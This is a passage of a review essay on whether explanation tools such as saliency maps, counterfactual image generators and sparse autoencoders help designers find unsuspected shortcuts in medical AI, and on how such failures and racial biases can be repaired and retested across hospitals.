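In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted faults in networks that read hand and knee X-rays or identify dog breeds. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added a hospital tag to every training image of a child who had not reached puberty. They also used a striped pattern and a blurred background as signals. They counted a network as faulty if adding a signal to other images made it give the answer linked to that signal more than 85%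 of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

The researchers then compared saliency maps from faulty and sound networks, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. When a hand X-ray contained the tag, four kinds of map from the faulty network scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map that marked only the tag, so a designer who already suspected the tag could have used the maps to support the suspicion. But maps from a sound network, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 against the same ideal map, so a marked tag is weak evidence that a network relies on it. The maps did not reliably reveal the blurred background even when the researchers knew it was there.

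The researchers also imagined a designer who doesn't know about the tag and examines only X-rays without one. They concluded that the maps would not alert this designer. However, for three of the four kinds of map, the similarity between maps from faulty and sound networks was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But a designer usually has one network and no sound copy to compare it with, and can't tell from an unfamiliar map that a hospital tag is to blame.

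In a more direct experiment, they asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how strongly they would recommend using a network that identifies dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious signals. Some participants saw only the network's predictions. Others also saw either SmoothGrad maps, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or the results of TCAV, which measures how strongly a concept chosen in advance affects the output.

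| Explanation shown | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

*Median recommendation in the study by Adebayo and colleagues.*

Without a warning, no group rejected the faulty network. SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, so they may have made people more cautious, but a 3 would not stop a hospital from using a network. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV results gave it a 2. TCAV can test only concepts that someone has already named, so this result is also about confirming a suspicion. None of the participants were judging a clinical system, and designers who know their data well might do better.

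Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that the explanations held more information than people could see. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on simple pictures of shapes, then trained a program to tell from an explanation which kind of network had produced it. On new networks, the program was right 72% to 83% of the time with saliency maps and 80% to 89% with influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing.

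This is encouraging for people who want to build better tools, but it does not solve the designer's problem, because the program learned from 70 networks that the researchers knew to be faulty in the same way as the ones it later evaluated. A designer worried about an unknown fault in a clinical model has no such collection.

### Saliency maps compared with radiologists' markings

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) tested whether seven kinds of saliency map mark the disease, using networks that detect ten findings on chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and a separate group of radiologists outlined it again to measure how closely experts agree.

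One measure was overlap, the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. If a map marks 100 pixels, a radiologist marks 100, and 50 are the same, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. The other measure, the hit rate, was how often the strongest point on the map fell inside the radiologists' outline. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but its overlap was on average 26.6% worse than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29.4% worse. It did worst on lung lesions, where its overlap was 76.2% worse, and it tended to do poorly on small or complicated shapes. On two findings, its overlap was better than the second group's.

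Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that a badly placed mark could come from an error in either the network or the map. This ambiguity matters more to designers than the averages do. If a map marks the shoulder of a patient with pneumonia, the network may have learned a shortcut, or it may have read the lungs correctly and the map misplaced the mark.

Their results for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, suggest that the map sometimes fails to show what the network used. The networks recognised these devices with an AUC of 0.969, but the strongest point on the map landed on a device only 36% of the time. A thin tube is a difficult target, and a network could in principle infer that a tube is present from other signs of serious illness. But more likely, the network detected the device and the map missed it. If so, a designer who checks maps for chest drains could fail to notice that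 a network relies on the drains.

Explanations can also differ between networks that do the same task. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes three networks that classified brain scans by stage of dementia, each with an accuracy above 82%. LIME marked some brain areas for all three networks and others for only some of them. The networks may have relied on different areas, as underspecification would predict, or LIME may have approximated some of the networks badly.

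Later attempts to grade the maps have not settled which ones to trust. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* measured how well a network's prediction recovered when it received only the parts of a chest X-ray that a map ranked highest. The best method scored 0.735, but Grad-CAM scored 0.594, which was worse than the 0.683 from choosing parts of the image at random. However, the measure also gave low scores to the maps that looked most focused to the researchers, who advise using it with caution.

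### Five skin cancer classifiers and two dermatologists

The best evidence that an explanation tool can raise new suspicions comes from a study led by Alex DeGrave, who also led the work on COVID-19 X-rays. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five systems that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. Two were smartphone apps, two came from academic research, and the researchers built the fifth to resemble the winner of a public competition. The study later appeared in a journal as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

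The researchers trained ten generators, one for each system on each of two image collections. Each generator redrew a photograph in two versions, one that the system classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. An earlier version of the method sometimes changed details that had no effect on the classification, so the researchers adjusted the training to discourage such changes.

Two dermatologists then independently examined thousands of these pairs without knowing which version the system had called malignant. For each pair, they said which picture looked more like melanoma and described any differences in their own words. Because they had no fixed list of differences, they could report things the researchers had not thought of.

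The most frequent difference for every system was how dark the mole was, which is reassuring because dermatologists use this too. But there were also differences in the surrounding skin, including brown spots, hair, fine grooves and a pink tint. One app called a harmless mole malignant partly because the skin around it had few visible grooves. A pink tint shifted one system's answers toward benign and another's toward malignant.

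To check the finding about the tint without using the generators, the researchers shifted the colours of 20,260 photographs and recorded how each system's output changed. The outputs changed in the directions expected from the audit, and the largest average change was a fall of 0.17 in one system's output. Lighting or camera settings could produce a similar tint in a clinic, so the explanation had revealed a practical risk, which the test confirmed.

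The dermatologists also often noted darker surrounding skin in the malignant versions, especially for the competition-style system, whose training images showed only light skin. Earlier research had found that such systems do worse on dark skin, but the dermatologists noticed this difference without being told to look for it. The pairs could not show whether the systems were reacting to skin colour or to poor lighting, because the generators changed both in similar ways.

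The audit still depended on what two people could see and describe. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that human biases could hide patterns peculiar to AI, and that the method reveals little about features that rarely appear in the images. The audit also counted how often a feature differed between the two versions, not how many patients the system misdiagnoses because of it. Some of the features may be useful. Brown spots, for example, can be a sign of sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma. Most of these leads would need further testing, but the researchers had no reliable way to edit most features one at a time.

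### Shortcuts in models trained without diagnoses

Many medical systems now build on a foundation model, a large network that learns from images without diagnoses. A fault in that network could pass to every system built on it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined one such medical model, PubMedCLIP, by using it to build a COVID-19 detector.

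The detector's accuracy was 88.6%, averaged equally over patients with and without COVID-19. It correctly classified every X-ray from the NIH. On X-rays from a more varied public collection, its accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly flagged 40% of patients without COVID-19.

To look for the cause, the researchers used a tool that explains why a network treats two images as similar by tracing the similarity to pairs of features, one from each image. For pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, much of the similarity came from printed text on both images. PubMedCLIP learned by matching images with written descriptions, and text in an image often helps with that task, so the fault may also affect other uses of the model.

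The explanation revealed the problem without any record of which collection each image came from, whereas comparing accuracy by collection required one. This is an advantage for the tool because a hospital's records may lack the detail an audit needs. However, Kauffmann and colleagues had deliberately pooled the X-rays as teams did early in the pandemic, so they had good reason to expect a shortcut.

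Their work on everyday photographs gives better evidence that explanation tools can reveal failures designers did not suspect. The tool showed that several general-purpose networks recognised pictures of fish mainly by the people in them. When the researchers kept only pictures that contained people and rebalanced the types of fish, one network's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.6%, so the explanation had pointed to a weakness that the original score did not show.

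### Searching inside the network for the unexpected

Some newer methods try to list everything a network has learned and pick out what doesn't belong. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) compares each neuron with a list of concepts the user expects. A person then inspects the neurons that match no concept on the list. In a network that classifies photographs, the leftover neurons for "ox" responded to palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, all common in the training pictures of oxen. When the researchers generated pictures of an Indian person, a cart and palm trees but no ox, the network ranked "ox" among its top five answers more than half the time.

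This procedure can lead users to suspect a failure they had not thought of, because they list what should be there and do not have to guess what might be wrong. It works less well when a neuron responds to several things at once, or to something too abstract for a person to recognise.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, used a language model for the inspection in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026). They recreated the chest drain problem in an extreme form, with 1,152 training X-rays, half showing a collapsed lung with a drain and half showing neither. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the internal activity of an existing X-ray network, then selected the 120 features, out of 12,288, that best separated the two halves.

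They then asked the language model Claude Opus 5.5 to score each feature from 0 to 10 for how clearly it marked something other than evidence of a collapsed lung. They did not tell it which X-rays had drains. It scored 38 features 8 or higher, including ones for drains, heart-monitor leads, printed text and the edges of the image. The researchers used these features to calculate eight directions in the network's activity. Together, the eight captured nearly all of the direction that the researchers had calculated from drain labels (0.983 out of 1).

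The method could save designers from reading thousands of features, and it found several candidates besides the planted one. But the language model's instructions were to look for medical equipment and other cues unrelated to the disease, so this did not test whether the method can find a fault nobody had imagined. The model's training data probably also covered chest drains, which researchers have discussed as a shortcut since 2018. The language model could not name an unfamiliar fault, such as a faint texture from one brand of scanner, so that fault might not get a high score.

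Designers can find scanner effects when they know which scanner produced each image. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) studied prostate cancer samples digitised in different ways. Using pairs of images of the same tissue from two scanning setups, they trained a simple classifier to identify the setup from 3,840 autoencoder features. The features with the largest weights were the most specific to one setup. Ignoring them improved predictions of relapse on images from other setups. The technique helped them locate the scanner's effect inside the network, but they had suspected the scanner from the start.

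Finding a suspicious part of a model also does not prove that the model relies on it. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, examined a network's 144 attention heads, the components that determine which parts of an image influence one another. One head put far more weight on a single patch of the image than any other head did. On 123 of 200 chest X-rays, it favoured the top left corner, where hospitals often print text. When the researchers painted over the corner, the head's attention to the lungs rose by half in those 123 images and hardly changed in the rest.

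Muhumuza and Kalenzi then switched off the same head in a network trained to diagnose chest X-rays. The diagnosis changed for 4.9% of the images in which the head had favoured the corner and for 5.2% of the other images. Switching off two other suspicious heads gave similar results. They believe that other parts of the network carry the same information, and conclude that auditing the network's internals "finds what behavioural testing cannot".

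The results are equally consistent with a less alarming explanation, that the head responds to text but the diagnosis does not depend on it. The researchers first found the head in a network trained on everyday photographs, not for diagnosis. A more direct test would be to paint over the text and see whether the diagnosis changes. Until someone shows an effect on diagnoses, the head is only evidence of a possible failure.

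### Does it matter that explanations are approximate?

Like Rudin, Boris Babic and co-authors object that post hoc explanations only approximate the model. They call these explanations "fool's gold", in a passage that Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring quote, and argue that the tools supply rationalisations, which may satisfy people's wish to question a system without improving their understanding of it. In one study that Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring cite, explanation tools produced intuitively reassuring accounts of untrained models, so a sensible-looking explanation is poor evidence that a model is sound.

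The objection does not apply equally to every tool. LIME fits a second model, which may misrepresent the first. A gradient map is calculated exactly from the real network, but it describes only the effect of tiny changes to one image. The real network classifies a counterfactual image, and any error lies in what people think changed in the image. A sparse autoencoder leaves out part of the network activity it describes. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, even the best reconstruction missed about 6% of the variation.

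Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring reply that people rely on imperfect explanations all the time. A human expert's account of a decision may not match the process that led to the decision, but colleagues still find the account useful. They suggest reducing the risks by combining several explanations, or by making doctors record their own judgement before they see the system's. They do not expect any single method to solve every problem that opacity causes.

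Their main figure, a gain of 4.7 percentage points in radiologists' accuracy with saliency maps, is weak evidence that the maps help find systematic faults. If a network detects a collapsed lung by the drain used to treat it, a radiologist who accepts its answer is correct, and the team's accuracy rises while the shortcut remains. They also accept, citing work by Adebayo and colleagues, that the tools may not reliably detect spurious correlations. Their defence supports giving explanations to doctors, but does not settle whether explanations show designers failures they did not suspect.

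### Raising a suspicion and confirming one

An inaccurate explanation does less harm if designers treat it as a lead, because they can test it and discard it if it is wrong. In the earlier example, checking one small group took 81 ill patients chosen from hospital records, compared with about 81,000 patients tested as they arrived. Suppose an explanation tool suggests 20 groups to check, and only two of them are real problems. Checking all 20 would take 20 × 81 = 1,620 ill patients chosen from records, so the tool would still save a great deal of work even though 90% of its suggestions were wrong.

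Designers cannot use the tool to show that a model is safe. If the tool finds no sign of a fault, the model may be sound, or the tool may be unable to show the fault, as with the blurred backgrounds. Even when the tool marks the expected place, the model may be relying on a shortcut there.

There is fairly good evidence that explanation tools can help designers confirm a failure they already suspect, provided that they follow the explanation with a direct test. Saliency maps often marked a visible tag when the network relied on it, and the scanner labels helped Witte and colleagues find the features to remove. The evidence that these tools help designers notice failures they did not suspect is mixed. Participants who had not been warned did not reject faulty networks when using the older tools, but the dermatologists described influences that nobody had listed for them. The dermatologists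 had advantages over those participants because they knew the subject, compared thousands of pictures, and saw changes across the whole image instead of marks on parts of it.

That comparison is unfair because the dermatologists were not searching for a planted fault, and nobody knows how many real faults they missed. In a fairer test, researchers could plant several faults in clinical models, including some that are hard to see, and ask doctors and designers to search for them using explanation tools, without hints. They would need to count false leads as well as faults found, and give another group the same amount of time to search by ordinary testing.

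## Can a failure be repaired without being explained?

Designers can switch off a faulty system without understanding it. Other repairs work only if designers know which patients the system fails, and some work only if they know why it fails.

| What designers must know | Possible repairs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| That the system fails | Withdraw it, limit its use, change the alarm threshold, or pass uncertain cases to a person | The fault remains, and patients may lose the system's benefits |
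| Which patients it fails | Add data from those patients, or train the model to reduce error in the worst-off group | The gains may not carry over to other hospitals |
| Why it fails | Change the training target, remove a shortcut, or edit a term in a readable model | The explanation may be wrong or incomplete |

Designers can know why a system fails without being able to follow the model's computation. For example, they may discover that they trained a network on the wrong outcome, which would explain thousands of errors, and still be unable to trace how it reached any one score.

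### Repairs that need no explanation

A hospital can withdraw a system as soon as somebody reports a fault, though many were slow to stop using Epic's first sepsis model. Withdrawal also removes the system's benefits. If the system in the Swedish breast screening trial turned out to miss cancers in one rare type of tissue, switching it off would also stop it from helping radiologists find extra cancers in everyone else.

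Limiting a system's use avoids some of that loss, but only if staff can recognise which patients to exclude. A hospital can stop using a fracture detector on people with metal hips, because the implant is obvious on the X-ray, but it can't do the same for people whose scans have a faint texture that nobody has noticed. The excluded patients also get no help from the system, which was the drawback of Epic's first-hour rule for sepsis scores.

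Changing the threshold works when the scores have shifted but still rank patients well. If a new scanner halves every score, designers can halve the threshold and restore the old performance exactly, even if they never find out what the scanner did. However, a new threshold cannot fix a poor ranking. The pneumothorax model ranked patients without chest drains poorly, so a lower threshold would catch more of their collapsed lungs but also cause many more false alarms.

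Sending uncertain cases to a person helps only if the model's errors fall among the cases it scores as uncertain. Suppose a model misses 20 collapsed lungs in a year, and the hospital sends every X-ray that scores between 0.3 and 0.7 to a radiologist. If 15 of the 20 scored below 0.3, the radiologist would see only five of them. A model that relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs may give a very low score to a patient who has no drain, so this repair could miss the patients who need it.

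Knowing the cause sometimes allows an easier repair than any of these. Once Winkler and colleagues had shown that surgical ink caused false alarms, clinics could photograph moles before marking them instead of changing the network.

### Training for the patients whom a system fails

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all patients, so a small group has little influence on the model. Worst-group training instead minimises the average loss in the group where it is highest.

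Suppose a designer can choose between two models. One has an error rate of 5% in a group that makes up 90% of patients and 30% in the remaining 10%, an average of 7.5%. The other has error rates of 8% and 12%, an average of 8.4%. If the loss is the error rate, ordinary training favours the first model and worst-group training favours the second. The designer has to record each training patient's group, but does not need to know why the errors occur.

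Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Mitigation*, repaired chest X-ray networks by replacing only the last layer, which turns the network's internal description of an image into a diagnosis, with a set of decision trees. This meant fitting about 20,000 adjustable numbers instead of about 8 million. They chose the settings that best balanced high overall performance with small performance gaps by sex, age and race. They also expanded the training set from 15,000 images to 35,000 by repeatedly adding the images the model was least certain about. Together, these changes reduced the gaps at Stanford, which had supplied the training images, and at a Boston hospital that had supplied none.

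As an illustration, they reported how often the model missed pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in women.

| Women | Missed before repair | Missed after repair |
|---|---|---|
| White | 15.9% | 14.9% |
| Black | 15.4% | 14.3% |
| Asian | 13.6% | 13.9% |

The largest gap fell from 2.3 percentage points to 1.0, but 0.3 points of that improvement came from missing slightly more cases in Asian women. The figures also need checking, because Mottez and colleagues state that they set the thresholds to catch more than 95% of cases, which does not fit miss rates of about 15%.

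Before the repair, the researchers looked for causes of the gaps. They found that radiologists disagreed about equally often for each group they could compare, and that a simple classifier could predict race from the network's internal representation with an AUC of 0.77. The repair used neither finding. It left the earlier layers unchanged, so the racial information is presumably still there, and a later update to the last layer could start using it again.

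Short retraining of this kind can take little effort. *SWiFT* (2025) describes a two-step method that reduced bias in skin models and chest X-ray models with about 10% of the original training effort and a small additional dataset. Designers still need records of patients' characteristics, which are often hard to obtain.

### When the target was cost instead of illness

Training for a neglected group cannot help much if the model is learning to predict the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type cover about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, the programme automatically identified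 patients with scores in the top 3% for enrolment and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their later health. If the score R measured health needs fairly, patients with the same score should have been equally ill on average, whatever their race:

E[illness | R, Black] = E[illness | R, White]

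At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. To estimate how this affected enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients of both races at the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

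This audit needed only scores and health records. To explain the result, Obermeyer and colleagues also needed to know what the algorithm was trained to predict, which outsiders rarely learn about commercial products. It was trained to predict the next year's medical costs, and by that measure it was nearly unbiased. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

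Cost was a poor stand-in for illness because patients incur costs only when they receive care. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and more dialysis. All the patients were insured, so the researchers suggest other barriers to care, including transport, work, childcare, discrimination and distrust of doctors. An algorithm that predicted these costs accurately would underestimate how ill Black patients were.

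The researchers then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the target, and looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Training target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs captured | Share of all active chronic conditions captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
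| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. None of these models came near 46.5%, the share under a simulated algorithm with no racial gap in health at the cut-off.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined health with cost, leaving the rest of the method unchanged. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This is good evidence that the new target repaired most of the bias in the scores, though it does not show how many patients received better care as a result.

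The designers had chosen the target themselves, so they could have inspected the cause at any time without interpreting the model's weights. But outsiders reported the problem, perhaps because the industry was judging these products by the wrong standard. The Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

Repairs that required less knowledge would probably have helped less. The algorithm already predicted cost about equally well for both races, so worst-group training would have had little to correct. Asking doctors to review the scores helped only a little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the programme had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions from the same score bands would have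 raised the figure to 26.9%.

Designers may be able to check a target before they build the full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports that a method called AEquity could identify the least biased of these three targets using data from 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. Designers would still have to think of the targets to compare.

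### Why deleting a variable may fail

The cost algorithm did not receive patients' race, so deleting race could not have fixed it. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) call deleting such data "fairness through unawareness". They point out that most of the remaining data may carry the same bias. Designers would then have to choose between deleting nearly everything and keeping biased data.

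A model can often recover a deleted variable from others. Suppose 30% of 1,000 patients at a specialist hospital have a disease, compared with 5% of 1,000 patients elsewhere. The designers delete the hospital's name to stop the model from relying on it. But the specialist hospital uses one brand of scanner for everyone, and only 100 of the other patients were scanned on that brand. Of the 1,100 people scanned on it, 305 (27.7%) have the disease, compared with 5% of people scanned on other brands. A model given the scanner brand can therefore reproduce almost all of the difference in disease rates between the specialist hospital and elsewhere.

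Deleting a variable can also remove information that would have corrected an error. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* set out to test whether removing race makes a model underestimate risk for minority patients even more, since the other variables may not capture how racism affects their use of care. In a study of postpartum depression cited in *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models*, giving some patients more weight in training reduced racial bias more than removing race did.

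Removing some of a model's predictors sometimes improves its results. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used a synthetic version of the patient data released by Obermeyer and colleagues. They kept future cost as the target but removed past costs and demographic details, cutting the number of predictors from 150 to 128. At every programme capacity, the smaller model identified more people who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. It also selected more Black patients for the programme.

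The paper gives a condition for when to expect this. Let Y be the outcome that matters, Y′ the stand-in used for training, Z the variable that designers might delete, and X the variables they would keep. If the full model is linear in Z, deleting Z improves predictions of Y when

E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] and E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)]

have opposite signs. In other words, among patients who are alike in X, a higher Z goes with more of the stand-in but less of the real outcome, or the reverse. Designers can calculate the second quantity from their data. They usually can't calculate the first, because they trained on a stand-in for want of the real outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues conclude that designers need a theory of how the data arose, so choosing what to delete requires a fair amount of explanation.

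Designers can randomly alter training images to make information about a patient's race or hospital less useful to a model, since they cannot delete it from an image as they could delete a column from a table. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that this improved fairness and made it harder for models to detect race.

### Removing one shortcut while another grows

Pahde and colleagues correct image models that rely on shortcuts. In skin cancer images, for example, plasters (band-aids) appeared mostly beside harmless moles, so a network could learn to treat a plaster as a sign that a mole is harmless. The researchers use explanation tools to reveal a suspected shortcut, find the direction in the network's internal activity that represents it, retrain or adjust the network to stop using that direction, and test the result. They report successful corrections in models for skin cancer, gut abnormalities,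 enlarged hearts and heart disease.

The correction can make the diagnosis less accurate if the network mixes the shortcut with real evidence. Pahde and colleagues give the example of skin tone, which a network may represent partly in the same way as the colours of a dangerous mole. Covering part of an image can also hide real evidence, because a tube or ruler may lie across the tissue that a doctor needs to see.

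Designers can also create training images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the answer. *RoentMod* (2025) does this with a program that edits real chest X-rays. In one shortcut it targets, a model detects a disease from signs of another that often accompanies it.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) examines what happens when such edits cover only some of a model's shortcuts. A simple model adds up the evidence for and against the correct answer, and it is right if the total is above zero. Suppose signs of disease contribute 2 points for the correct answer, a chest tube contributes 1.5 points for or against it, and a hospital label contributes 2.5 points for or against it.

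| Patient | Before repair | Tube ignored | Tube and label ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube helps, label misleads | 2 + 1.5 − 2.5 = 1 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 | 2 |
| Both mislead | 2 − 1.5 − 2.5 = −2 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 | 2 |

Removing the tube shortcut improves the worst score from −2 to −0.5, but the model now gets the first patient wrong because the tube had been compensating for the misleading label. Researchers call this the Whac-a-Mole effect.

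Alavi found the same pattern in a network that classified bird photos in which both the background and a watermark predicted the type of bird. Training the network to ignore the background reduced its accuracy on photos with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Training it to ignore the watermark reduced its accuracy on photos with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Accuracy in the worst group still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% when the network ignored the background, 85.8% when it ignored the watermark, and 98.2% when it ignored both. These were not medical images, but a chest X-ray can easily contain several shortcuts at once.

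Bad edits can introduce a new fault. In 5% of the edited pictures, Alavi replaced the bird with one of the other type but kept the old label. Accuracy in the worst group then fell from 93.4% to 63.4% for the network trained to ignore only the background. The medical equivalent would be a program that accidentally erases a collapsed lung when it erases a chest drain from an image.

Alavi's experiments also suggest when changing only the last layer will work. In the bird network, which had first been trained on a large collection of photographs, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy to 95.7%. In a network trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs, with four strong shortcuts in the pictures, the same method reached only 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for retraining the whole network. The second network had relied on the shortcuts so heavily that its earlier layers had never learned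 to represent the animals well, and changing the last layer cannot add information that the earlier layers do not supply. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes a useful alternative, in which a specialist "teacher" network also guides the middle layers.

### Repairs that worked at the original hospital

The best evidence on whether such repairs still work on new data comes from *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024). They used six methods to train 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, then tested them on X-rays from Boston and on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. For most X-ray findings, they measured fairness as the difference between groups in how often the model missed disease.

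Ordinary training produced large gaps between patient groups. For enlarged hearts, the miss rates for patients aged 18–40 and 80–100 differed by 20 percentage points. The more information about age, race or sex a model's internal description contained, the larger its gaps tended to be. In models that decided whether an X-ray was normal, the correlation for age was 0.82. This suggests the models used demographic shortcuts, though a correlation alone cannot prove it.

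One of the repairs was worst-group training. Another, adversarial training, pits two networks against each other. The second tries to predict a patient's group from the first network's internal description, and the first learns to diagnose disease while making the second fail. Roughly, training minimises

L(disease) − λL(group)

where λ sets how strongly the designers want to remove information about the group. They need to know each patient's group, but not which parts of the image reveal it. This matters because Gichoya and colleagues could not find out how networks recognise race.

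In Boston, both repairs could close the gap for enlarged hearts with little change in AUC. Giving more weight to rarer groups also helped in some cases. But when the task was to judge whether an X-ray was normal, models with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger differences between groups in how well predicted risks matched reality. Fairer models also did worse on some other performance measures.

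A model's fairness in Boston did not reliably predict its fairness elsewhere. Yang and colleagues measured the correlation between the two for 16 combinations of finding and patient characteristic. For pleural effusion and age, it was 0.98, so the models that were fairest in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere. For collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so the fairest models in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations and weak in another three. Overall accuracy carried over much more consistently, so a hospital that checked only accuracy could have missed the problem.

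Removing demographic information still helped. Across 42 combinations of outside collection, finding and patient characteristic, adversarial training gave the smallest average gaps of the six methods. Choosing the model with the least demographic information also worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Designers could therefore reduce the gaps on average without explaining the visual cues, but they could not tell from the Boston results at which hospitals the repair would fail.

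They also need medical knowledge to decide whether to remove the information. For example, Yang and colleagues note that sex directly affects breast cancer risk, so a model that ignored it could be worse for patients.

### Retesting a repaired model

Hospitals can reasonably trust an unexplained repair under the conditions in which designers have tested it, but its success in one hospital is not enough reason to trust it in another. An explanation makes it easier to predict where a repair will work, but designers should still test the repair, because the explanation may be wrong and the model may still rely on other shortcuts.

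Alavi notes that two accounts of how the training data arose can both fit the data perfectly but imply that different features will stay reliable. Retesting therefore has to include cases that separate the disease from the suspected shortcut. In *MIMM-X*, Fay (2025) uses test sets that reverse the relationship found in training. For instance, if most of the training patients with fluid around the lungs were men, most of those in the reversed set would be women. A model that does equally well on both sets has avoided that shortcut. Fay acknowledges that other features linked to the diagnosis could still bias the predictions.

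Designers should also change several suspected shortcuts together. In one of Alavi's experiments, a network had eight shortcuts that all pointed to the same answer. Changing one at a time rarely altered the prediction, because the other seven outweighed it. A test that counted altered predictions therefore found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while measuring small changes in the score revealed all eight.

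Showing that a small gap has closed takes many patients. When designers compare two groups' miss rates, the earlier formula for the number of ill patients becomes, for each group:

n = 1.96² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

When miss rates are about 15%, measuring the gap between two groups to within one percentage point takes about 9,800 cases in each group. Mottez and colleagues reported that the gap fell by only 1.3 points, so a hospital with a few hundred cases could not confirm that the repair worked there. It could learn more by running the old and new models on the same patients and examining every case where they disagree. It should do this for all groups, including those that the old model served well, because the repair may have moved errors from one group to another.

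A hospital adopting the repaired model could first run it without showing doctors its outputs, and compare those outputs with confirmed diagnoses in the groups that the original model failed. The comparison must use the outcome that matters to patients. Retesting the algorithm that chose patients for extra care against cost would have missed its original bias, while retesting it against illness would show how much of that bias remained. Until the hospital has enough cases, it can keep sending the affected patients to a doctor without explaining the fault.

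## Does a language model's written reasoning help designers find its errors?

The pneumonia models had 46 features, which designers could have checked one at a time. A language model accepts any text, and nobody can list everything that might appear in a patient's notes or a question typed into a chatbot, so designers can't list the possible failures in advance. But language models also write out reasons for their answers, which look like the explanations that earlier systems lacked. If those reasons are accurate, designers could find faults by reading them.

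These models are already in wide use. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that healthcare organisations are trying them out for administrative work, patient education and clinical decision support. It suggests that the most common use may be informal, by patients who ask a general chatbot such as ChatGPT for medical advice without supervision. *Same child, different risk* cites 2024 survey evidence that the public finds language models about as trustworthy as search engines for health questions. Developers are also building clinical agents on the leading commercial models, as *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) reports.

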